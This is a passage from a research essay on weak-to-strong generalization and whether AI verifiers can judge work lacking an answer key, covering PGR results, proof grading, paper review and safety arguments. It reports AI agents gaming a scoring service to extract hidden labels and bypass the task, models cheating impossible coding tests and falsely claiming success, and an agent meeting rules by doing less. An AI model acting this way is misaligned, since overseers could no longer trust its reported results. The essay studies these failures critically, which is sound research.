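If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6.

A PGR of 0.6 may be less reassuring for oversight than it sounds, because PGR doesn't measure which mistakes remain. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the supervisor gets 60 per cent of them right, and a student trained on correct labels would get 80 per cent. If a student trained on the supervisor's labels agrees with it on 90 per cent of the questions it gets right and 55 per cent of those it gets wrong, the student's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.72. This student has recovered 0.6 of the gap but still repeats more than half of its supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisors were people, they would be least likely to notice those mistakes.

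PGR also requires true labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, so nobody can calculate it for a task without an answer key.

### What the 2023 experiments found

All the language models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

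| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language benchmarks, with yes-or-no answers | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss" raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles, predicting the best move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
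| Reward modelling, predicting which reply people preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the replies, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence loss is an extra training term that strengthens the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. In chess, the team had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised an even larger one. Neither method worked in every setting, and the chess method made no difference in reward modelling.

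Reward modelling is the closest of the three to training a verifier, since a reward model scores another model's output. It also had the worst results, and Burns and colleagues left open why. Extra training on the replies helped, which suggests that the students didn't readily represent what made one reply better than another. Combining that training with stopping at the ideal moment raised PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment required the true labels.

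The "true" labels in this setting were human preferences between ChatGPT replies. A PGR of 1 would therefore have meant only that the student predicted those preferences as well as a model trained on them directly, whether or not the preferred reply was correct.

The language benchmarks better supported the idea that weak labels draw out what a model already represents. On some of those tasks, the team used true labels to train simple classifiers to read the answer from a model's internal activity. A classifier was 72 per cent accurate on an untouched base model and 78 per cent accurate on one first trained on weak labels, compared with 82 per cent for a model fully trained on true labels. The second classifier was also clearly more accurate than the students trained on weak labels. The faulty labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, although the students often didn't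 give those answers themselves and reading them out still required true labels.

The models had probably seen many of the benchmark questions, or similar ones, in their original training text, which would make the answers easier to draw out. To check this, Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with image models that had never seen a labelled picture. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy. The better student reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, a PGR of 0.42, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers before.

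### AI agents take up the problem

Scores on preference tasks stayed low until April 2026, when Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that AI agents had closed nearly the whole gap on one of them, predicting which of two chat replies was better. Wen and colleagues had given nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the job of raising PGR, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter one as student. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

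The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and get the PGR back. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some of the 0.97 probably comes from keeping whatever happened to score well.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how a student can end up better than its labels. It treats the supervisor as a faulty instrument whose error rate varies from example to example, and combines each label with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model gives reply A a 70 per cent chance of being better. The supervisor prefers B, and on pairs like this one it is right 60 per cent of the time. The odds in favour of A are then

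$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 1.56$$

which is a probability of 61 per cent, so the method trains the student mostly towards A, against the label. After each round of training, the student's improved opinions replace the old ones and the method estimates the supervisor's errors again.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied mainly on the strong model's own consistency. It looked for a direction in the model's internal activity along which "A is better" and "B is better" get opposite scores. This search needs no labels, but it doesn't reveal which end of the direction means "better", so the method used the supervisor's majority opinion to decide. It then used agreement between these scores and the labels to choose training examples, and adjusted the student to give the same verdict when the two replies swapped places.

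#### Moving the methods to other tasks

Wen and colleagues then applied the agents' two most successful methods to mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed new settings but no other changes to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code, apparently because it relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

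These two tasks are the kind of verification this plan requires, so the mathematics result is encouraging. It shows that a small model trained on poor labels can learn to check solutions almost as well as one trained on true labels. But the verifier itself did not transfer between tasks. The same methods worked in each new subject only after the student trained on new labels from the supervisor.

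The trial on a production model, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own preference data, was less successful. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the strong model's probabilities were too close to 50% to correct many labels. In the example above, if the model had given A a probability of only 52%, the odds for A would have been 0.72, and the supervisor's label would have stood. The team asked the model to choose between A and B without reasoning first, and letting it reason might have moved its probabilities further from 50%.

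Anthropic's announcement describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the full write-up identifies it as the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried in production, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it would work there.

#### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it. On code, agents ran the programs against their own tests to find out which ones worked, bypassing both the supervisor and the student's abilities. Others worked out which language model had written each program and which models were most often correct.

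Some agents attacked the scoring service. If an agent changes its prediction for a single test example and PGR goes up, the new prediction must be right. Agents used this to extract the labels of the five examples they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very tight, about ten over hundreds of hours. The team disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones.

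They could catch them because they could read the agents' code and had true labels to compare with. On the "fuzzier" work Anthropic eventually wants to reach, such as judging how well a research project is scoped, the agents couldn't search for a method in the same way, because there would be no PGR to raise. They would have to find a method on checkable tasks and transfer it, as the team did with code and Sonnet 4. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, put agents to work on ten faults such as deception and sycophancy, but it relied on public benchmarks that already measure them.

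### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the supervisor learnt from the same kind of data it later labelled. Humans grading advanced AI work would often be judging things outside their experience, like a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training supervisors on one set of data and having them label another.

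When they trained an image supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones, the student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion. The table gives some of their other results with ordinary training. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except in the preference rows, which show how often GPT-4o preferred the model's replies. PGR is calculated from the averages shown, so it differs slightly from some of the paper's values.

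| Supervisor learnt from | Then labelled | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | Similar photographs | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 0.61 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 | 0.06 |
| Tissue images | Images from other hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 | 0.03 |
| Satellite images | Images from other times | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 | −0.01 |
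| Indian medical exams | US medical exams | 25.7 | 27.6 | 36.4 | 0.18 |
| Harmless replies | Harmless replies | 59.8 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 0.23 |
| Helpful replies | Harmless replies | 59.8 | 61.4 | 67.0 | 0.22 |

In two cases, the image students could have more than doubled their supervisors' accuracy but gained almost nothing. On the medical exams, the supervisor was right about as often as random guessing among four options would be, so a student could learn little from its labels.

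The preference rows look better, since performance barely dropped when moving from helpfulness to harmlessness. But the student had three times as many training examples in the unfamiliar setting, which may have hidden a larger drop.

Jeon and colleagues improved on these results by using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the best supervisor the most weight, although it never saw a true label. With three supervisors, the average PGR on the three unfamiliar image sets rose from 0.02 to 0.16. However, the student starts by training only on examples where all the supervisors agree, which include any mistakes they all share. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random seeds. Human graders differ in more ways, but if they all found the same bad safety argument convincing, this method would train the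 student to accept it from the start.

### Truth or approval

Many rules could fit a set of human labels, including reporting what is true and predicting what the labeller would say. These two rules give the same verdict wherever the labeller is right, so only examples the labeller gets wrong can distinguish them.

Training on human labels favours the second rule. If people grade 1,000 arguments and misjudge 50, a verifier that reports the truth disagrees with 50 labels, while one that perfectly predicts the graders disagrees with none. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained only to fit weak labels should copy its supervisor exactly, giving a PGR of zero.

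This worry comes from theoretical work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even in the worst case. They use the term "human simulator" for a model that answers as a person would instead of giving its own best answer. Such a model need not be trying to deceive anyone, since it has learnt to match the labels it was trained on.

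Ordinary tests wouldn't expose it either. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. A laboratory trains a verifier at level 1, finds that it does well at level 2, and decides to rely on it at level 3. But people's checks are mostly right at level 2, so a verifier that only predicts their approval would also do well there. It would fail at level 3, where people can't tell whether an answer is right. Sun and colleagues' finding of transfer from easy to harder mathematics would be better evidence, because their final test used an answer key instead of people's opinions.

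#### Why the students beat their supervisors anyway

If copying the supervisor fits the labels best, the students in 2023 should have done worse. One explanation is that they trained only briefly. Reward models with much weaker supervisors often became more accurate and then less accurate within the first pass through the training data, as they began to learn the supervisor's errors. Another explanation is that a large model has trouble predicting a small model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them.

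Burns and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the kind of mistake while holding the error rate fixed. When the mistakes were random, students could average them out and became much more accurate than their labels. When a student could reproduce its supervisor's reasoning exactly, it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In the most extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. This reduced the average PGR from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

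Human mistakes are probably closer to the predictable kind, because a model trained on large amounts of human writing has had plenty of practice predicting what people think, including when they are wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may overstate how well human supervision would work.

Checking labels for consistency may not help. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a study of training without human labels, five people guessed which of two blog posts had a male author. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 per cent of those on the test examples were right.

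This argument applies less to the agents' methods, which use the strong model's own predictions to override some labels instead of simply fitting them all. That helps if those predictions tend to be correct. But they may depend just as consistently on something else, such as which argument sounds more expert. If graders also tend to prefer the argument that sounds more expert, the labels and the model's predictions will tend to agree on the wrong answer when that argument is wrong.

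### Can mathematics and code settle it?

One reply to this objection is to use labels from an answer key, which don't record anyone's approval. If a formal proof checker rejects a proof that most mathematicians would accept, a verifier that predicts approval gets the example wrong, and training pushes it away from predicting approval. With enough such examples, the verifier should learn to report the truth.

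The reply is right about mathematics, provided the training set contains problems that people misjudge. People are nearly always right on easy problems, so error-free labels there fit both rules equally well. The labels also have to be right about the reasoning, and a correct final answer to a hard problem doesn't guarantee that the reasoning behind it is correct.

A third possibility outside mathematics and code is that a verifier reports the truth wherever it has learnt that an answer key exists and predicts approval everywhere else.

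| Work to judge | Reports the truth | Predicts approval | Mixes the two | Answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof with an obvious gap | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
| Proof with a gap that most people miss | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |
| Unsound safety argument that convinces people | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | No |

Proofs with hidden gaps rule out the verifier that always predicts approval, but the mixed verifier judges every proof and program correctly, so none of them can rule it out.

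I don't think we can tell without experiments whether training will favour a single rule over a mixture. A single rule is simpler, but a model can easily tell which kind of work it is judging, since a proof looks nothing like a safety argument. Chat models have also usually been trained a good deal on human preferences outside mathematics, which gives them practice at predicting approval there.

#### Number labels and political claims

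In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran some of the closest experiments. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using statements that one number is larger than another, and then used it to judge other material. They compared it with methods that use no labels.

On school mathematics problems, the classifier had to pick the correct solution from two. One version of the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation or a change of tense lowered it much less.

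The results for political claims were worse. The claims came from a fact-checking website, and each had a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Although the classifier trained on numbers had learned from error-free labels, its answers matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate. The same was true of every other method except some that combined many label-free classifiers.

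The same training worked much better for spotting malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier trained on numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87, well above what the label-free methods reached when nearly all their training examples were safe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. The tests with the agreeing character and the political claims used only the smaller model, so a larger one might have done better on them.

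Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but all the methods were roughly equally confident about both. If a verifier behaves like this, a score of 0.93 for a safety argument doesn't even show that the verifier can judge the question.

These experiments used classifiers and prompts, with no written reasoning and no further training of the language model, so a fully trained verifier could behave differently. They also only weakly test the reply about answer keys. Everyone can tell which of two numbers is larger, so the training labels included no cases where the true answer differed from the one people would approve.

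#### Is there one signal for truth?

The reply would be more convincing if models used the same internal signal for truth in every subject. A verifier that learnt to read the signal in mathematics could then read it elsewhere. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. Each classifier detected the kind of falsehood it was trained on almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.95. But classifiers trained on other kinds failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model says something false to agree with the user. A classifier trained on every kind, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them.

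Base models, which haven't yet been trained as chat assistants, showed a smaller split between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. Chat training seems to widen the split, which is a bad sign for a verifier built from a chat model. A classifier that has never seen sycophantic lies would miss falsehoods that people like to hear, and those are the cases in which truth and approval differ.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes the idea of a deep split. In twelve models, 40 to 87 per cent of the attention heads (small components of the network) that mattered most for lying also mattered most for sycophancy. The paper attributes an earlier finding of limited overlap to differences in how the prompts were written. It also found that fully trained classifiers for the two tasks still pointed in almost unrelated directions, because they had learned task-specific details along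 with the common signal.

The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. A common signal for falsehood could exist even if a classifier trained in one setting misses it in another. If so, the information the plan relies on exists, but labels from mathematics and code aren't enough to make a verifier use it.

A fairer test of the reply, which none of these studies ran, would be to train a verifier on proofs and programs that people often misjudge, then try it on questions in law or medicine that experts have settled but laypeople usually get wrong. The question about the man hit with a bottle would qualify if most laypeople think he has to prove who hit him. A mixed verifier would accept the popular wrong answer, but so would one that didn't know the law, so the test would need questions that the underlying model answers correctly when asked directly.

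## How well do verifiers judge work that has no answer key?

Researchers usually test verifiers on work without an answer key by comparing the verifiers' verdicts with expert judgement. This works fairly well for written proofs. A proof has no final number to compare with a reference, and no program can check it unless someone translates it into a formal language, but mathematicians mostly agree on whether it holds. Experts agree less about scientific claims, and even less about policy or the safety of an AI system.

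Researchers have mostly tested general models, not verifiers trained on mathematics or code, as judges of work that has no answer key. The results are therefore better evidence of what language models can do than of what that training adds.

### Written proofs

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to read a whole proof, write an assessment and end with a verdict of right or wrong. They started from three reasoning models that had learnt by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained them on 20,904 labelled proofs instead of final answers. Most of the labels came from other language models. Three models gave each proof a total of five verdicts, and the team kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches of proofs and rejected 12 of the batches. In the other 18, they agreed with the models 94.3 per cent of the time.

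The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after this training, on the team's own test set and on two outside collections with human grades. The outside collections are *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) and ProofBench, which *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced.

| Model size | Own test set | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
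| 8B | 71.6 → 76.8 | 70.8 → 75.7 | 59.3 → 67.5 |
| 14B | 71.9 → 79.0 | 69.4 → 77.4 | 59.8 → 68.5 |
| 32B | 72.5 → 82.4 | 70.2 → 81.3 | 56.9 → 69.4 |

In the team's own test set, 141 of the 238 proofs are correct, so a judge that approved everything would score 59 per cent. Before they trained on proofs, the models scored only 12 or 13 points higher.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the 97 wrong proofs by type of fault. Their figures imply that the 8B verifier caught about 44 per cent of wrong proofs before training and 57 per cent after, and accepted about 90 per cent of correct proofs both times. If half the proofs it judges are correct, about a third of those the trained verifier accepts will be wrong.

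What these verifiers learn seems to depend a lot on which proofs they are trained on. Another 8B verifier, trained from the same base model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, scored 82.0 on that corpus but only 64.6 on the *ProofVerifier* test set, seven points below the base model. Yang and colleagues' own 8B verifier also fell below the base model, to 69.9, when they left out proofs written under varied prompts. When they restyled the test proofs to read like posts on a mathematics forum, the fully trained version scored 58.2 and the base model 56.7. If the restyled set kept the same balance of right and wrong proofs, approving every proof would have scored at least as well as the verifier, though they describe the result as robustness because the verifier still beat the base model.

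Strong general models do much better on some proofs. On the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 89.3 per cent of the time and human judges 90.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made a harder test from six problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct proofs and introduced subtle errors, such as applying a lemma without justification, each meant to cost a certain number of points out of seven. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs. The team measured agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa:

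$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one grader gives *i* points and the other gives *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. None of the 14 general models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even when given a correct proof and a marking scheme. When given only the problem and the proof to be graded, the best model reached 0.53. The second setting is closer to oversight, because a laboratory has no correct safety argument to use as a reference.

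#### Verifiers trained on final answers

A direct test would have a verifier trained only on final answers judge proofs that experts have graded. None of these studies did this. Ospanov and colleagues came closest. They had four general models grade each proof 16 times, then used two mathematics step verifiers to choose among the gradings. One was Math-Shepherd, whose training labels came from final answers. In eight comparisons with a majority vote over the 16 grades, the step verifiers did better in two, equally well in one and worse in five. But they were scoring comments about proofs, a kind of text they had never trained on, so the results are weak evidence of how they would score the proofs themselves.

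There is reason to expect verifiers trained on checkable problems to do badly. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad solutions in which a model reached the right answer by guessing or by an invalid step with an inequality. Training on final answers rewards a verifier for approving these solutions. The models that Yang and colleagues started from give some indirect evidence. Those models imitated DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on reinforcement learning on checkable answers, yet the 8B model missed more than half of the wrong proofs until it was trained on proofs.

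### Rubrics as a substitute for answers

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points attached, that a model uses to score work. Marking schemes for olympiad problems are rubrics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) has a grading prompt whose scheme lists checkpoints that earn points, items that earn nothing, and deductions. The prompt includes an instruction to treat the scheme as guidance, because a valid proof may take a different route.

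*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* gives the most favourable result. Its grader, a strong general model given reference solutions and marking schemes, differed from expert grades by an average of 0.93 points out of seven. When the grader chose the best of 16 proofs, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a judge that only marked proofs right or wrong and 4.62 for selection by human grades. The grader closed 78 per cent of the gap between the right-or-wrong judge and selection by human grades.

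In the olympiad study, the reference solution and marking scheme together raised agreement with experts by only 0.06 on average. Some smaller models got worse with them, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference proof. Even with both, three of the four most closely examined models gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average.

Ospanov and colleagues improved on this by having a model defend each possible grade in turn and then rate how fair each defence was. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63. But the method needs the reference proof and the scheme. A model given extra training still seemed to need them too. Training on artificially flawed proofs raised a 27B model's agreement from 0.36 to 0.47 with the reference material, and from −0.11 to 0.06 without it. The team ran this model without written reasoning, which probably made grading without the reference material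 especially hard.

All of these rubrics came with a known correct proof. Ospanov and colleagues say that writing a good rubric without such a proof is an open problem, and they doubt that their approach would work for reviewing new theorems or for open-ended science.

### A critic trained on code

The closest test of a code-trained judge outside code comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model to critique code, then applied it to ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. The critic found hundreds of errors, even though most of the tasks had nothing to do with code.

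This is evidence of transfer, and it is more relevant to oversight than a multiple-choice score because the critic found faults that people had missed. But a count of successes doesn't show how many errors the critic overlooked, and the critic also reported problems that weren't there. GPT-4 could criticise text before this training, so the code training can't explain all of the critic's success.

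### Errors in scientific papers

Published papers have no answer key, but researchers can make a partial one by inserting errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors, each of which undermines one of a paper's key claims. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and counted how many each of twelve AI reviewers found.

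The table gives some of the percentages, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. All five reviewers use general models. Skepthical is the team's own system and combines several models with programs that check calculations and a step that reads the cited papers. "Detailed" means a long prompt that tells the model what to check, and "Brief" means a one-sentence request for a referee report.

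| Reviewer | Citations | Calculations | Mathematics | General | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, brief | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
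| Gemini 3.1 Pro, brief | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |

The best systems found most of the errors, including more than half of the subtle ones. The detailed prompt helped Claude Opus 4.7 a great deal, even though it contained no answers for any particular paper. A general checklist may therefore be useful even where nobody can write a marking scheme.

In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest to catch. They misreport what another paper found, so the text around them can look sound. This is the false-premise problem again, and more careful reading doesn't solve it. Skepthical did best because it always opened the cited paper. A version of Claude with access to a library of preprints could have done the same, but its logs contain no retrievals. In machine learning, the models seem to have caught many of these errors from memory.

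Two small open models did far worse, finding less than 3 per cent of the errors in either field. One had trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, but learning to write like a reviewer had not taught it to find these errors.

#### False alarms

Recall, the share of errors that a checker finds, means little without precision, the share of its complaints that are right. Precision is harder to measure because real papers contain errors that nobody has catalogued. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used language models to judge the complaints because experts would have cost too much, and acknowledges that it had no gold standard for those judgments.

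Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on copies of the papers without inserted errors. Skepthical raised 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8 per cent were clearly false. Language models judged many of the complaints, while programs checked the mathematics and calculations. People checked the scoring for only one paper, and only the scoring of whether inserted errors had been detected.

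Across the stronger reviewers, 30 per cent of complaints about mathematics in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning were false, compared with 3 per cent of general complaints. The models may be worst at judging mathematics, but I suspect the gap is partly because a complaint about an equation can be proved wrong, whereas a complaint that a paper's methods and results don't fit together is harder to refute. A low rate of false complaints is less reassuring for work in which almost any complaint is defensible.

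#### Real errors and real research

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones scientists make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports tests on 29 real errors in equations and proofs, from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them in a single pass, and Google's tool, which uses much more computation per paper, found 26. These are impressive results for full-length papers, but the set is small and its errors are of the kind closest to checkable mathematics.

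Both tests leave out most of what a referee has to decide. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded questions such as whether the experiments were adequate or important controls were missing, because these generally lack a clear right answer. Whether 3,000 test conversations represent what will happen after release is a question of this kind.

In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. This suggests that competent engineering is a poor guide to research quality. However, two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the study tested general models as researchers, not as verifiers.

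### Policy, law and written rules

There is little direct evidence on how well verifiers judge policy and legal arguments. The legal studies described earlier used multiple-choice questions, and the political claims that misled Canavan and colleagues' classifiers came with a fact-checker's verdict, so both had answer keys. Few studies, if any, measure how often a judge model is right about an open-ended policy argument, and such a study would be hard to run. If experts disagree about a housing policy, a model's agreement with one of them doesn't show that the model is right. The policy's effects may also take years to appear and may have several causes.

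A programmer can make some written policies checkable by turning them into rules. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, did this for AI agents that use tools such as email and bank transfers while attackers hide instructions in the data the agents read. A program checked every action against rules such as not sending email to an address the user never mentioned. Yu then trained an 8B agent to prefer its own successful, compliant runs over runs that broke a rule. Training on banking and travel tasks reduced the share of runs that broke the rules from 34.8 to 16.7 per cent on a set of office tasks left out of training.

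In this October 2026 experiment, an agent learnt how to act, and a fixed program judged its actions. The program learnt nothing and could check every action in both training and testing, so the result is not evidence that verifiers transfer to work without an answer key.

The transfer was narrow, even as evidence about agents. The office tasks shared two tools and two types of condition with the training tasks, and most of the improvement came from the shared tools. Violations involving file deletion, which was not in the training tasks, rose from 3.9 to 8.3 per cent. Yu based this test on a single training run and claims "measurable transfer, not general policy semantics".

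The study also shows that rules can fail to serve their purpose. The program found violations in 71 successful training runs, but in 26 of them the user had asked for the forbidden action. An agent can also comply with the rules by doing less. When Yu trained on all three sets of tasks, the agent stopped creating calendar events for travel, and its success on travel tasks that required changing something fell from 64.3 per cent to zero.

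### Safety arguments

No benchmark measures how well a verifier judges an overall safety assessment. Based on the nature of the work, Bowkis and colleagues argue that such assessments could be badly wrong even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming.

Like Griffin, they start from the point that a laboratory can't safely test a powerful system in the situations that matter most. It has to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must judge how far a result on a stand-in applies to the real system. That judgement is fuzzy, and work that looks checkable can involve fuzzy judgements too. For example, an AI agent that automates safety tests has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a conversation.

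People are often wrong about such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, and it took experiments and a new theory to change their minds. Later results usually expose mistakes like this, but they could come too late for a release decision.

These errors could be harder to find in AI-written research than in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

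Bowkis and colleagues support this with examples of errors by current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure. But researchers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures can't show how often errors escape detection in safety research.

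#### Ten papers that share an assumption

The last step concerns evidence that rests on shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a system isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose the laboratory starts with even odds that its system is scheming, and that each favourable result is three times as likely if it isn't. Ten independent results would reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a chance *q* that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming system would produce favourable results just as often as a safe one. After *n* favourable papers,

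$$P(\text{scheming}) = \frac{q + (1-q)\,3^{-n}}{1 + q + (1-q)\,3^{-n}}$$

If *q* is 10 per cent, the probability of scheming is 9 per cent after ten papers and still 9 per cent after a hundred. The laboratory would be far too confident if it multiplied the results together, even with a verifier that judged every paper correctly. To prevent this, the verifier would have to notice what the papers have in common, including unstated assumptions.

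Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train AI systems for such judgements, and a problem with each. The first is to train on a checkable substitute and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model learns to predict the results of bad tests. The second is to split a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check. Some of the parts will still be matters of judgement, though, and existing methods have no good way to combine correlated parts.

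I think the argument about correlated evidence is the strongest part, because it holds even for a verifier that is excellent at judging single papers. The claim that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is less certain, because AI systems could also find errors that human reviewers miss, as the tests on scientific papers suggest.

### Leike's case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that simple training methods have worked better than he expected. Anthropic's best overall measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the conversation. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), which behaved better than the models released in May. He calls the measure very imperfect but finds that other tests and users' impressions show the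 same trend.

The third model in this arrangement is a general model that judges work with no answer key. For now, people can read the conversations and see whether its verdicts make sense. Leike expects this to change when models do things that people no longer understand. Improving a system would then feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust", and he considers this problem unsolved.

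He also guesses at why his team made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. The fuzzy tasks they had labels for may not benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning would not have helped. If so, the failure may be weaker evidence than it seems about tasks that do need long reasoning. But it would also mean that the available labels are for the wrong tasks.

He proposes working around the problem. Some alignment research already has a score, such as the PGR that Anthropic's agents raised in April 2026. For research without one, he suggests that researchers could write a rubric, train against it and revise it until it is hard to game. If models have poor taste in research ideas, they could try many and replicate the most interesting findings.

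For the release decision, a rubric might give points for explaining how the 3,000 test conversations were chosen and for considering whether the system could recognise a test. A general model could probably check that the argument covers these topics, which would catch careless omissions. It would still take judgement to decide whether the explanation is right, and a generator trained on the rubric could learn to cover every topic without improving the argument.

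#### The exchange on correlated errors

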